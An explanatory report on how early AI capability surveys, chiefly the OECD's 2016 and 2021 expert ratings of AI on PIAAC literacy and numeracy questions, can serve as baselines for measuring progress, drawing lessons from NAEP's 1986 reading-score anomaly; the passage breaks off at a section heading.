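# Early surveys of AI capability as baselines for measuring later progress

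## What a capability baseline is and when two scores can be compared

A survey of AI capability records what AI systems could do in one or more domains at a stated date. It may give the percentage of questions answered correctly, a level on a scale from simple to expert performance, or a list of tasks that systems could and could not do. Research institutes, universities and international organisations have produced such surveys for about a decade, mostly to describe the technology of the day. Later researchers can also use them as baselines for measuring progress.

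A scored record of this kind is a snapshot. It becomes a baseline when someone measures change from it, and a later measurement meant for comparison with it is a repeat. Many snapshots make poor baselines because the people who produced them were interested in the present and did not record the details needed for a repeat, such as the exact questions or the instructions to the judges. Many snapshots use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. A single question or task within a test is an item.

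A baseline and one repeat measurement give the average speed of change between them, and a third measurement begins to show whether progress is accelerating. If the baseline covers several domains, the comparison also shows where systems improved, for instance a great deal in reading and hardly at all in handling objects. Forecasters also need baselines to make predictions that can be checked. People can argue indefinitely about whether AI came to "understand language" within five years, but they can check whether it scored 80 percent on a named benchmark, provided the benchmark hasn't changed since the forecast.

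### What a score can rest on

Expert judgement is the easiest evidence to collect. An assessor describes a task to specialists and asks whether current AI could do it. The main advantage of this method is that it works for tasks nobody has tried on a machine. But specialists know their own subfield best and may be a year or two behind on others. They also have to fill in whatever the question leaves open, such as whether a system counts if it would need six months of engineering first. Two equally well-informed people can give opposite answers because they made different assumptions about that.

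An assessor can instead collect results from published papers. Measurements are better evidence than opinions, but the assessor doesn't control what was measured. Researchers tend to publish successes on tests where success looked possible, and each team runs its system in its own way. If there is no published result for a task, AI may have failed at it or nobody may have tried.

Assessors who run the tests themselves control the conditions and can describe them exactly. But testing costs money, and a test covers only what somebody can turn into items and score. Results can also be too low, because a clumsy instruction or too little computing power may hide an ability that a more skilful tester would have brought out. A failure is therefore weaker evidence that a system lacks an ability than a success is that it has one.

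Performance in real work comes closest to what most people want to know, but it is the hardest to interpret. Employees correct the system's mistakes and give it the easier jobs. If a firm leaves a capable system unused for years because of cost, law or habit, records of its use understate what AI could do. Workplaces also change too quickly for anyone to repeat the measurement under the old conditions.

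### Five things that move a score

Suppose a survey gives AI a score of 40 in one year and 60 five years later. Some of the 20 points may reflect improvement in AI ability, which the survey is meant to measure. For example, a newer translation system might get more of the same sentences right under the same conditions. But the difference also includes the effects of any changes in the items, raters, test setup and scoring rule.

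A test item's difficulty can change even when its wording stays the same. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* gives an example from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's long-running test of what schoolchildren know. A science question on acid rain appeared in four assessments between 1978 and 1988 and became easier, presumably because the news media had covered the subject rather than because pupils had learned more science.

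When people score a performance, the score depends partly on the raters. If one panel takes "can AI do this?" to include laboratory prototypes and the next counts only products on sale, the ratings will fall even if the technology has not changed. Such a shift is a panel effect. School tests with written answers have a similar problem. In *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, Mazzeo and von Davier urged the organisers of PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds, to invest more in checking that scorers apply the same rules from one round to the next.

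The test setup is everything around the AI model during the test, including prompts, tools, computing budget and the number of attempts. Allowing more attempts can by itself raise a score sharply. If attempts are independent and one success is enough, a model that solves an item 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of passing it when given ten attempts.

The same answers can get different scores if the scoring rule changes. Until 2015 the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that runs PISA, counted questions left unanswered at the end of a test form as wrong. Since then it has treated them as if they were not part of the test. A pupil who reaches 40 of 50 questions and gets 30 right would score 60 percent under the old rule and 75 percent under the new one. The OECD did not recalculate its past results but widened the margin of uncertainty around comparisons over time,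 which is honest but makes small trends harder to detect.

### Points and errors

Even when none of these four has changed, the size of a gain depends on how it is measured. If a system rises from 50 to 90 percent on a benchmark and later from 90 to 98 percent, the gains are 40 and 8 percentage points, and progress seems to have slowed to a fifth of its former pace. But the system's errors fell from 50 per 100 answers to 10, and then from 10 to 2, which is a fivefold reduction each time.

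Both counts are correct. If each item stands for a separate job, the rise from 50 to 90 percent added 40 jobs per hundred, and the rise from 90 to 98 added only 8. But many real tasks are sequences of steps that must all succeed. If a task has twenty steps and each succeeds independently at the benchmark rate, the chance of completing it is about one in a million at 50 percent, 12 percent at 90 and 67 percent at 98, so most of the practical improvement comes from the 8-point gain.

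Large school testing programmes partly avoid this problem by modelling the chance of a correct answer as a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. If all the items are equally hard, the two steps correspond to ability gains of 2.2 and 1.7 units, so the second is about three quarters of the first. But no formula can make scores near the top of the scale fully reliable. On a test of 100 items, the last step is a difference of eight answers, and if the answer key contains three mistakes, a system that answers every item correctly will score 97.

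### The reading scores of 1986

In the 1980s, American testers saw how much a change of setup can distort a trend. NAEP was then testing a national sample of about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. Its staff planned to publish a study of reading trends since 1971, but the 1986 results showed steep falls among 9- and 17-year-olds. The 17-year-olds' scores had fallen since 1984 by about two years of normal progress. NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, told the reporter Robert Rothman that if the drop had been real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem".

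*Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) set out good reasons to doubt the fall. Thirteen-year-olds' reading scores and the results in other subjects looked normal, and test publishers and state officials had seen no similar fall on their own reading tests. NAEP held back its report while it checked possible causes, including the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day of testing, but found none that fitted. The first technical investigation, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left the many small changes NAEP had made to the test between 1984 and 1986, but their effect could not be estimated from the existing data.

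The changes had looked harmless. Mazzeo and von Davier write that the 1986 booklets reused passages and questions from 1984 but put them in different positions and surrounded them with different material. Reading had shared a booklet with writing in 1984, but in 1986 it appeared with mathematics and science and, for the seventeen-year-olds, subjects such as history and computer competence. Each block had more questions and ran a minute or two longer. The ink colour and line length also changed, and pupils filled in an oval instead of circling the answer.

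An outside panel, chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford University, also blamed the test. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports the panel's finding that NAEP had tested 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had asked more background questions, which may have hurt weaker pupils in particular. The 1984 scores might also have been unusually high. Panel member Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading specialist, dissented. She thought the decline was real and pointed to the retreat from phonics in the early grades. Haertel replied that curricula do not change fast enough to produce such a fall in two years. His argument is plausible, but it shows only that a real decline was unlikely, so an experiment was needed to settle the dispute.

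NAEP ran one in 1988. At each age, it drew two randomly equivalent samples of pupils and gave one the 1984 test with the 1984 procedures and the other the 1986 test with the 1986 procedures. Both groups were tested in the same year, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the measurement. Mazzeo and von Davier put the differences at 2 to 8 points on NAEP's 500-point reading scale. In standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, the smallest difference was 0.05, and the differences at ages 13 and 17 were 0.16 and 0.22.

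The official table of averages, *Student proficiency in reading, by percentile and age*, shows that the largest change in any age group between consecutive assessments from 1971 to 1984 was 5.0 points. From 1984 to 1988 the seventeen-year-olds' average rose from 288.8 to 290.1, and the other two groups' averages moved by less than a point. Rearranging a booklet could therefore shift scores by several times as much as they changed over those four years. The table has no column for 1986 because NAEP decided never to report that year's reading results.

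Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, who led the analysis for NAEP's contractor, the Educational Testing Service, published it with four colleagues as *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). Their rule is still cited: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Rothman (1990) reports in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that they also advised NAEP to use new items for long-range trends only after those items had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

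The experiment measured the changes as a bundle, so it could not separate the effect of the ink from that of the question order, although Zwick (1992) later attributed part of the drop to changes in the order and context of the items. The 1990 analysis still found a slight decline from 1984 to 1986 at all three ages, with a recovery by 1988, and reported that this was not fully understood. The uncorrected scores of the thirteen-year-olds had risen slightly, so the new booklets seem to have raised that group's scores while lowering the others'. If so, applying a single correction to all three groups would have made the thirteen-year-olds' scores less accurate. Three decades after the episode, Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, still allowed that its causes might never be fully understood.

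### Why AI tests wear out

Following the rule strictly would mean never changing a test, but schools change what they teach. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) notes that frameworks have to move with the curriculum, "Yet, to measure change, assessments must stay the same." NAEP therefore runs two assessments, a main one that follows the curriculum and a long-term trend test that keeps its questions and procedures as steady as possible. When NAEP has to alter something, it conducts what Haertel calls a bridge study, giving the old and new versions at the same time, as it did in 1988. These methods don't fully stop a test from ageing. NAEP dropped science from the trend test in 2004, mainly because much of the content was badly out of date.

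A fixed reading test can remain useful to schools for decades. The average score for American seventeen-year-olds was 285.2 in 1971 and 286.9 in 1996, far below the maximum in both years. AI systems improve much faster, so a test that separates them well at first may soon reach saturation, meaning that the best systems score too near the maximum for the test to distinguish them. After that, the same test will not show further progress.

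The other problem is that test questions can leak. Few children in any NAEP round have seen the questions before, because NAEP keeps most of them secret and never reuses those it has published. (By the early 1980s, so few old secret questions were left that the shortage became one of the main reasons for redesigning the assessment.) Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the internet. Once a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they can end up in the training data of every later model. This is known as contamination, and it means a higher score may reflect memorized answers. Reusing an old AI test therefore risks scores that have stopped changing or that rise because of contamination, while writing a new test breaks the comparison with earlier scores.

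When a test changes, an assessor who still has access to an old AI model can run it on the new version. Schools have no equivalent, because nobody can bring back the seventeen-year-olds of 1984 to take the 1986 booklet. Suppose the old model scored 40 percent on the original test and scores 30 percent on its harder replacement, where a new model scores 65 percent. Comparing the new model's score with the old model's original score gives a gain of 25 points, but the gain is 35 points when both models take the replacement test. The assessor needs a working copy of the old model and a record of how the first assessor ran it. This method doesn't work for a baseline built on expert judgement, because the same panel would have to judge again knowing only what its members knew the first time.

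## The OECD's 2016 rating of AI on an adult skills test

In 2016 the OECD used expert judgement alone to rate AI on an adult skills test. Stuart Elliott, who led the study, gave 11 computer scientists the test questions and asked them which ones a computer could answer. The study aimed to find out which work skills machines were about to match, and Elliott (2017) called it exploratory in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*. It became a baseline when the OECD repeated the study in 2021 with a changed rating scale and a partly new panel.

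### Why a test made for people

AI researchers already had many benchmarks, but the OECD did not start from them. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the OECD's methods, explain that these often measured one narrow task and that nobody had combined them into broad abilities that a policy maker would recognise. The benchmarks also missed some skills that matter for people and did not always allow a comparison between machine and human performance.

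The OECD's own Survey of Adult Skills had none of these drawbacks. Usually called PIAAC, after the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, it tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, about 250,000 adults took part in the first cycle, between 2011 and 2018. The questions imitate things adults read or work out in ordinary life, such as a job posting, an e-mail or a household budget.

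PIAAC's most useful feature for a study of AI is its record of how people do on each question. This provides a human reference score, meaning the result of a described group of people on the same test. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* reports that the average adult correctly answers 50 percent of the literacy questions and 57 percent of the numeracy questions. AI's score can therefore be compared with people's immediately, which is rarely possible with a new benchmark.

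PIAAC's organisers also reuse questions. According to NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, 30 of the 52 computer-based literacy questions came from two earlier international surveys. These shared questions let researchers place scores from different tests on one scale, a process called linking. Anyone repeating the AI rating years later could expect to find the same questions, with difficulty values already established from the answers of a large sample of adults.

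### The 500-point scale

PIAAC puts questions and people on the same 500-point scale. The OECD works out a question's difficulty from the share of adults who answer it correctly, and scores each adult by the number and difficulty of the questions they get right. A person's score is the difficulty at which they have a 67 percent chance of success. In an example from the OECD's *Reporting the results of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, an adult who scores 300 in literacy has a 67 percent chance of correctly answering a question at 300, a 95 percent chance at 250 and a 28 percent chance at 350.

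The 67 percent threshold is a convention. If it were 50 percent, every question would sit lower on the scale, because it takes less skill to have an even chance of answering a question correctly than a two-in-three chance. A score of 300 also doesn't mean that someone can answer every question up to 300 and none beyond it. Human results on PIAAC give a person's chance of answering each question correctly, whereas the 2016 panel gave a verdict on each question. The two can be compared only by the share of a set of questions that a person or a machine would get right.

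The OECD divides the scale into levels to make the numbers easier to read. Level 2 starts at 226 points, Level 3 at 276, Level 4 at 326 and Level 5 at 376. Elliott's 2018 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, describes one question from Level 3 and one from Level 4. In the Level 3 question, the reader looks at a web page about international telephone calls and has to find out when to use a certain calling code. In the Level 4 question, the reader looks at search results for books on genetically modified food and has to identify the book that criticizes the arguments on both sides. Half of American adults scored at Level 2 or below in 2012, so they could not reliably answer either question.

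### Two days and 127 questions

The Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science research in the United States, hosted the panel for two days. Social scientists who study AI and the economy had recommended some of the members, and computer scientists had recommended the rest. Together, the members covered natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with ordinary language), reasoning, commonsense knowledge, computer vision and machine learning.

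The panel counted a technique as current if the research literature had dealt with it sufficiently, even if nobody sold a product that used it. Future techniques did not count. No laboratory had built a system for PIAAC questions, so a strict reading would have meant answering No to every question. The panel therefore allowed for some adaptation. A research team could spend one year and up to $1 million fitting current techniques to the test, for instance by training a system on similar examples. Elliott compares this to what a large company might spend to automate reading tasks that its staff perform often.

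Each expert then worked alone, rating AI on 57 literacy, 56 numeracy and 14 problem-solving questions by answering Yes, Maybe, No or Don't know. A group discussion followed. Baret and colleagues think a long meeting in person was necessary because the experts had to work out what the rating task meant before they could do it. But the meeting was expensive, limited the number of people who could take part, and left little time for individual reflection.

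The shortage of time also weakened the evidence. According to the OECD, an expert who knew of a relevant technique could do little more than mention an article about it, and the group could not work towards a shared understanding of what computers could do. If only one or two members knew that a machine could already handle some kind of question, the others may well have kept answering No.

### From votes to a score

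Elliott took the mean rating for each question and then averaged those means across all questions. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), the OECD's report on the repeat, recounted the 2016 answers under a majority rule. It counts a question as solvable if most experts say that AI can answer it and unsolvable if most say that it cannot. It drops questions without a majority, and the score is the share of solvable questions among the rest. The 2016 percentages that the OECD now compares with later ones come from this recount and differ from the figures in Elliott's report.

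The rule has two versions because the experts answered Maybe so often. One version ignores the Maybes. The other counts each Maybe as half a Yes and requires more than 50 percent of all ratings, including the Maybes, for either Yes or No to be the result.

Suppose 4 of the 11 experts answer Yes, 2 answer Maybe and 5 answer No. If the Maybes are ignored, the question counts as unsolvable, by 5 votes to 4. If each Maybe counts as half a Yes, Yes and No each have 5 of 11 ratings, or 45 percent. Neither passes 50 percent, so the question is excluded from the calculation. Elliott's averaging would keep the question and count it as about 45 percent of a success. If one expert changed from No to Yes, the question would count as solvable under both versions of the majority rule, while the average would rise only to about 55 percent.

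Counting each Maybe as half a Yes favors AI. If five experts say No and six say Maybe, the Noes make up only 45 percent of all ratings and the question is dropped, even though every firm answer was No. If five say Yes and six say Maybe, the Yeses come to 8 of 11 and the question counts as solved. This is probably part of why the literacy score was higher when the OECD counted Maybes this way.

Any majority rule also magnifies narrow margins. If the experts split six to five in AI's favour on every question, the score would be 100 percent, against 55 percent under averaging. The OECD prefers the majority rule because its results are easier to interpret, but admits that it disregards minority opinions. Under averaging, a score near 50 percent looks like middling ability when it may only mean that the experts disagreed. Neither rule is clearly better. Keeping the individual answers mattered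 more for the baseline, because it let the OECD apply the same rule to both years.

### Literacy

When "Maybe" ratings are excluded, the majority judged that AI could answer 55 percent of the literacy questions. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* breaks this figure down by difficulty. The table compares the result with the expected performance of an adult who scores 275 points, at the border between Levels 2 and 3.

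| Difficulty of the questions | Literacy questions on the OECD's published list | AI in 2016, by majority | Adult with 275 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 100% | 95% |
| Level 2 | 15 | 71% | 80% |
| Level 3 | 24 | 48% | 46% |
| Level 4 and above | 12 | 20% | 16% |

The two columns are close. Elliott worked from the averages and put computers a little lower, at about Level 2 in literacy. He reached the same conclusion when he left out questions on which an expert was unsure, questions on which the panel disagreed, or experts with extreme views. In the panel's judgement, the share of questions computers could solve falls steadily from one level to the next, so difficulty for people was a fair guide to difficulty for computers.

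The 20 percent figure for the hardest questions is unreliable because it rests on so few questions. There were twelve, which cannot yield exactly 20 percent (two would be 17 percent and three would be 25), so some must have been dropped for lack of a majority. If ten remained, the experts judged AI able to solve two of them, and one expert changing a rating could have moved the result by ten points. On about 40 percent of all the literacy questions, three or more experts answered Maybe or Don't know.

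To get an upper bound, Elliott also counted a question as solvable if at least three of the 11 experts thought it was, in case only a few of them knew of a new technique. This brought computers close to Level 3. In an October 2017 article, Elliott wrote that AI was approaching that level in both literacy and numeracy, and 89 percent of adults in OECD countries are at or below it. The main finding of the 2017 report, that 62 percent of workers used these skills daily at a level computers were close to reproducing, seems to be based on the same upper bound. Another 13 percent used them daily at a higher level, and 25 percent did not use them daily. The 62 percent would have been smaller if the report had used the panel's central estimate for literacy as the dividing line.

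### Numeracy and problem solving

In the recount, AI scores about 80 percent in numeracy for 2016, which is 14 points above the level the OECD reported for 2021 and higher than the 74 percent that an adult at Level 3 would get. Few people who followed AI in 2016 would have guessed that it was so much better at everyday arithmetic problems, which include pictures, tables and bits of text, than at reading.

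The individual ratings varied widely, which is good reason to distrust the number. The OECD published them for the six experts who later took part in the repeat. Of the questions each expert answered firmly, Ernest Davis said Yes to 19 percent, Art Graesser to 21 percent, Ken Forbus to 51 percent, Vasile Rus to 70 percent, Jim Spohrer to 91 percent and Jerry Hobbs to 98 percent. All six had read the same questions under the same ground rules. About half of the numeracy questions also drew three or more uncertain answers.

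The OECD suggests that the panel may have overestimated AI in numeracy, because researchers had done little work on mathematical problems like PIAAC's and the experts had little evidence to judge from. This explanation is plausible, and it means the 2016 numeracy score is mostly guesswork and a poor baseline for measuring later progress.

The problem-solving questions ask people to use e-mail, web pages and spreadsheets. In one, they sort replies to a party invitation into folders. In a harder one, they read several messages and use an unfamiliar booking site to settle a clash over meeting rooms. The panel rated this skill separately, according to the OECD's *Assessment of computer capabilities to answer questions*. Elliott concluded that computers were close to most working adults in all three skills, including this one. But there were only 14 problem-solving questions, so each was worth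 about seven percentage points. The OECD's recount covers only literacy and numeracy, and the 2021 panel did not rate problem solving, so nobody has used the 2016 study as a baseline for that skill.

### Three forecasts for 2026

Davis, Forbus and Graesser also rated what AI would be able to do in 2026. Elliott considered ten years the longest realistic planning horizon for research. By majority vote, meaning two of the three, they expected AI to answer 91 percent of the literacy questions at Level 3 and 80 percent at Level 4 and above. In numeracy they expected 86 percent at Level 3 and 40 percent at Level 4 and above.

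The last of these forecasts is lower than the full panel's rating of what AI could already do in 2016. The three forecasters were the panel's greatest sceptics about numeracy, so the apparent ten-year decline on hard numeracy problems comes from comparing different groups of experts. Their forecasts should be compared with their own ratings for 2016. There are also only six numeracy questions at Level 4 and above, and a result of 40 percent can only mean two out of five.

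The literacy forecasts show how much the counting rule can matter. Elliott used them as a second upper bound on AI's abilities in 2016 and read them as close to Level 3. But an adult in the middle of Level 3 answers only 29 percent of Level 4 questions, while the majority count of the forecasts gives 80 percent, about the same as an adult near the top of Level 4. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the majority rule counts two yes votes out of three as a full success, while averaging counts them as two thirds of one. Such votes are bound to be common with only three raters.

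### A system nobody built

Each Yes in the 2016 study is a judgement about a hypothetical system. Elliott concedes in the Issues in Science and Technology essay that the analysis rests on such judgements rather than on the performance of working systems. He argues that the panel members were well placed to gauge the state of the art because they were prominent researchers with a broad knowledge of the literature on language systems.

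The instructions also asked the raters to predict how far a team would get in a year with current techniques and a million dollars. Different guesses about the team may partly explain why the numeracy ratings varied widely, but we can't distinguish those guesses from disagreements about the techniques using the votes alone.

The ratings are also hard to check afterwards. Somebody could run a surviving language system from 2016 on the PIAAC questions today. If it correctly answered a question that the panel had rated No, the panel was too pessimistic. A failure on a question rated Yes would be only weak evidence that the panel was too optimistic, since a Yes meant only that a system could succeed after a year of further work.

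The experts' explanations are in some ways better evidence than their votes. In literacy, they distinguished questions that a keyword search can answer from questions that require an understanding of the text. A program can get close to the answer about telephone calls by searching the page for the calling code. In the question about genetically modified food, no word leads to the right book, so the program would have to understand what each description means. Later assessors can use this distinction. If machines start answering the book question, the way they handle language has changed, and that conclusion holds even if a single vote would have changed the panel's majority.

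### What a human test leaves out

The panel raised an objection to using human tests on machines. Test writers leave out abilities that nearly everyone has, because measuring them would not reveal differences between people, but a machine may lack those abilities. One numeracy question shows a picture of packaged bottles and asks how many there are. At 129 points, it is the easiest numeracy question on the OECD's list, and most adults find it trivial, but the experts gave AI their lowest rating on it. A computer could easily have done the counting, but the packaging hid too much of the bottles for a program to recognise them.

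The question is therefore a misleading measure of numeracy. Some experts proposed first listing the abilities each question requires and then rating AI on each ability. The OECD decided against this because the experts would first have had to agree on a set of categories. When it repeated the exercise, it instead asked them to write down which parts of a task AI could carry out.

The seriousness of the objection depends on how the score is used. No was the right answer for a study of work, because an employer who wants bottles counted doesn't care whether the machine fails at arithmetic or at seeing. But the objection is a real problem for measuring progress. Better image recognition could raise the numeracy score without any change in how well machines handle numbers, and readers would credit the wrong ability.

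Human tests can also overstate a machine's ability. Someone who can work out a discount from one price tag can usually do it from another, so a few questions are enough to show a general skill. Some of the experts in the OECD's work doubted that this holds for AI, which may learn to pass a test without acquiring the wider ability behind it. The OECD replies that this problem, known as overfitting, affects every test of AI, and that it later gave its experts a fuller description of the skills to reduce it. This is a fair defence of PIAAC when it is compared with other tests, but it does little to justify comparing AI with adults. The 2016 ground rules allowed a team to spend a year fitting a system to this one test, and no adult prepares for PIAAC in that way. A computer "at Level 2" would get about as many PIAAC questions right as a Level 2 adult, but it might still fail on a payslip or a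 tenancy agreement that the adult could read easily.

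## The 2021 repeat of the OECD rating

In December 2021 the OECD asked a panel of computer scientists for the second time to rate whether AI could answer the PIAAC questions. The literacy score rose from 55 to 80 percent, which fits the progress in language technology during the five years between the ratings. The numeracy score fell by 14 points. AI had not become worse at everyday mathematics, so the fall must have come from the measurement, and the experts' individual ratings and discussions help to explain it.

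### What stayed the same and what changed

The second panel rated the same literacy and numeracy questions as the first, under the same main rules, which allowed one year and $1 million for adapting current techniques to the test. Six of its 11 members had served in 2016. The OECD found the other five (Chandra Bhagavatula, Anthony Cohn, Yvette Graham, José Hernández-Orallo and Michael Witbrock) mostly through recommendations from the first panel. In September 2022, the OECD added four specialists in mathematical reasoning, who rated only numeracy.

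| | May 2016 | December 2021 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 11 | 11, six of them from 2016 | 4 specialists |
| Skills | Literacy, numeracy, problem solving | Literacy, numeracy | Numeracy |
| Possible answers | Yes, Maybe, No, Don't know | 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, Don't know | As in 2021 |
| Discussion | Two days in person | Four hours online | Online |
| Money for adapting AI to the test | $1 million | $1 million | Budget of a major commercial AI project |

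In 2016 the experts said whether AI could solve a task, and in 2021 they said how confident they were that it could. To compare the two years, the OECD counted 2021 ratings of 0 and 25 percent as No, 50 percent as Maybe, and 75 and 100 percent as Yes. This conversion is reasonable but not quite neutral. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), some experts in the first panel had answered Maybe because they were uncertain, while others had meant a hesitant Yes. The main count for 2016 left out both kinds of Maybe, but in 2021 a hesitant expert could choose 75 percent, which counted as a Yes.

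The new scale probably made little difference in literacy, where about 40 percent of the questions drew three or more uncertain answers in both years. In numeracy that share fell from about half to 18 percent, even though there were more raters. There, the new scale may have turned many Maybes into firm answers. The OECD offers another explanation, that researchers knew more about AI and mathematics by 2021.

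The experts also had more time. They received the questions a week ahead and had two weeks to fill in an online survey. Ten days later they met online, each with a handout that showed their own ratings next to the group's average. They could change their answers afterwards, but none of the 11 did. The OECD modelled this process on the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, see the group's result and rate again until they agree. The method is meant to spread information that only one or two members have and to stop a forceful colleague from swaying the rest.

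### Literacy

In both years, the majority thought AI could answer all the easiest literacy questions. Ratings rose only at Level 2 and above, for the full panels as well as for the six people who served on both.

| Difficulty of the questions | All experts, 2016 | All experts, 2021 | Six returning experts, 2016 | Six returning experts, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 63% | 93% |
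| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 33% | 76% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 22% | 78% |
| Whole test | 55% | 80% | 48% | 85% |

The six returning experts are the best anchor in this comparison, an anchor being anything kept the same across two measurements to link them. By their ratings, AI gained 37 points, compared with 25 for the full panels. The difference comes from the change in panel members. The five people who left had given middling to high literacy ratings in 2016, which raised the first score. Their replacements included the two lowest and the two highest raters of 2021, and on balance they lowered the second score. The full-panel results therefore understate how much the returning experts raised their ratings.

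Good independent evidence supports a large gain. In 2018 developers introduced large pre-trained language models such as ELMo, GPT and BERT, which learn once from huge amounts of text and then serve as the base for many specific applications. These models raised the best results on most language benchmarks, and the experts often mentioned them in their discussion. The OECD reasonably takes the higher ratings to reflect this progress.

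The size of the gain is less certain at the top of the scale. In 2021 the panel reached a majority on ten of the twelve hardest questions and judged seven of those ten solvable, a score of 70 percent. The rise from 20 to 70 percent amounts to about five questions. When the OECD required two thirds of the experts to agree, only seven questions remained and the score rose to 86 percent. Averaging the ratings, as Elliott had done for the first study, made the improvement since 2016 at this level smaller.

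The 2021 panel still considered some kinds of reading difficult for AI. It expected AI to answer 94 percent of the questions that ask for a piece of information in a text, 71 percent of those that ask how parts of a text relate to each other, and 44 percent of those that ask the reader to evaluate a text, for example by judging whether it is credible or well argued. The OECD puts the average adult at 57, 43 and 37 percent on the same three groups, so AI's expected lead was small only on evaluation. The 2016 panel had seen a similar divide between questions that a keyword search can answer and questions that require understanding.

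### What six raters can prove

The OECD used a t-test to check whether the experts' average literacy ratings had risen by more than chance would explain. A t-test compares the difference between two averages with how much individual values vary. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. The OECD calls the increase significant both for the full panels (t = 1.5, p = 0.08) and for the six returning experts (t = 2, p = 0.05).

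That is generous, since researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 and neither result clearly meets this standard. The t-values also imply that both tests were one-sided, meaning they treated only a rise as possible evidence of change. The more common two-sided test allows for change in either direction and would give p-values of about 0.15 and 0.10. A one-sided test is defensible for literacy, since nobody expected AI to get worse at reading, but a reader should know which test the OECD used. For numeracy, the OECD reports a one-sided p-value of 0.19 for the full panels and a two-sided p-value of 0.65 for the six returning experts, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

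With only six people, almost no realistic change would reach a two-sided p below 0.05. The average change would have to be slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, so the six people's ratings would have to move a long way and more or less together. Five of the six raised their literacy ratings, but if each rating had been equally likely to go up or down, at least five would have gone up in 11 percent of cases.

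The tests also assume that the raters are independent, but these experts read the same papers, and some recommended others for the panel. If they all misjudged a new technique in the same way, their shared mistake would look like agreement in the t-test. Even a tiny p-value would show only that the ratings rose, not that AI improved, because the experts may have changed how they read the question. Vasile Rus, the only returning expert whose literacy rating fell, said he had done so.

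### The fall in numeracy

The OECD puts AI's numeracy score for 2021 at 66 percent, an apparent decline that it calls "implausible". The score fell at every level of difficulty, including by 35 points at Level 4 and above. The drop at Level 3 was 19 points according to the main report, but 16 according to the OECD's later volume on methods.

The largest of these falls is the least meaningful because it rests on so few questions. In 2021 the experts reached a majority on five of the six numeracy questions at Level 4 and above, and judged two of those five solvable, which gives a score of 40 percent. The 2016 score of 75 percent can only mean three out of four. The drop of 35 points could therefore reflect one fewer question with a Yes majority and one more question on which the experts reached a majority at all.

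The 2021 score also rests on narrow majorities. On the average numeracy question, 62 percent of the experts with a firm opinion sided with the majority, compared with 74 percent in 2016. With 15 raters, a few of them undecided, 62 percent is about eight votes to five. Two thirds of the experts agreed on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, but on 48 of the 57 literacy questions. The OECD admits that a single vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable and that the results may be arbitrary.

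Averaging the ratings makes the fall at the upper levels smaller but doesn't remove it. The four specialists' ratings don't explain the fall either. The OECD compared them with the ratings of the other 11 and found small differences. The 11 were a little more pessimistic at most levels and 12 points more optimistic at Level 2.

### One general system or many narrow ones

The OECD favours the explanation that the experts were rating different things. It had told them to imagine one system for the whole numeracy test. Some took this to mean a general system that could handle varied mathematical problems as flexibly as a person, including problems not on the test. No such system existed, so they gave low ratings. Others treated each question as a separate problem and considered whether a team could train a system to solve it, so they gave much higher ratings.

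One question the experts discussed shows the difference. It presents the logbook of a saleswoman who travels by car and asks how much she should be reimbursed for her last trip. The answer requires multiplying the miles by a fixed rate and adding a daily allowance. One group argued that developers could train a general question-answering program on enough similar tables, and rated the question as solvable. The other group did not dispute this, but rated the question as unsolvable because they thought it would take far more work to build solutions for all the other questions and combine them in one system.

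They also had different designs in mind. One optimist proposed a set of specialised programs, with another program that recognises the type of question and passes it to the right one. This design could use existing technology, but it would be brittle and of little use outside PIAAC. Some of the pessimists imagined a single model that learns from text, images and tables together. Researchers were still developing such models in 2021, which is consistent with the pessimists' low ratings.

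According to the OECD, the two camps largely agreed about the technology. Both thought that a collection of narrow programs could pass the test and that general mathematical ability was out of reach. The discussion changed no one's mind because the experts had given sensible answers to different questions. They did not lack information about AI that a colleague could have supplied.

Under the majority rule, such a misunderstanding can change the score drastically when the experts are narrowly split. Suppose all 11 experts agree that narrow programs can solve every question and that a general system can solve none. If six of them rate narrow programs and five rate a general system, AI scores 100 percent. If one of the six rates a general system instead, the score falls to zero, although no expert has changed their opinion about AI.

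The same ambiguity affected the literacy test, but less. Some experts thought that matching the wording of a question to a passage would be enough for certain items, while others insisted that a system must interpret meaning. The panel split evenly on several questions with graphs. But most literacy questions consist of text, which experts could compare with familiar language benchmarks. The numeracy test mixes pictures, maps, tables and diagrams, so it matters much more whether one system has to handle all of them.

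It is unclear how much the wording of the instructions contributed to the fall. The report on the repeat mentions the request to imagine one system only in connection with 2021, but the OECD later said both PIAAC studies had included it. Either the request was new and the OECD changed the question, or it was old and the experts read it differently the second time, so the two numeracy scores don't measure the same thing.

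### The six returning experts

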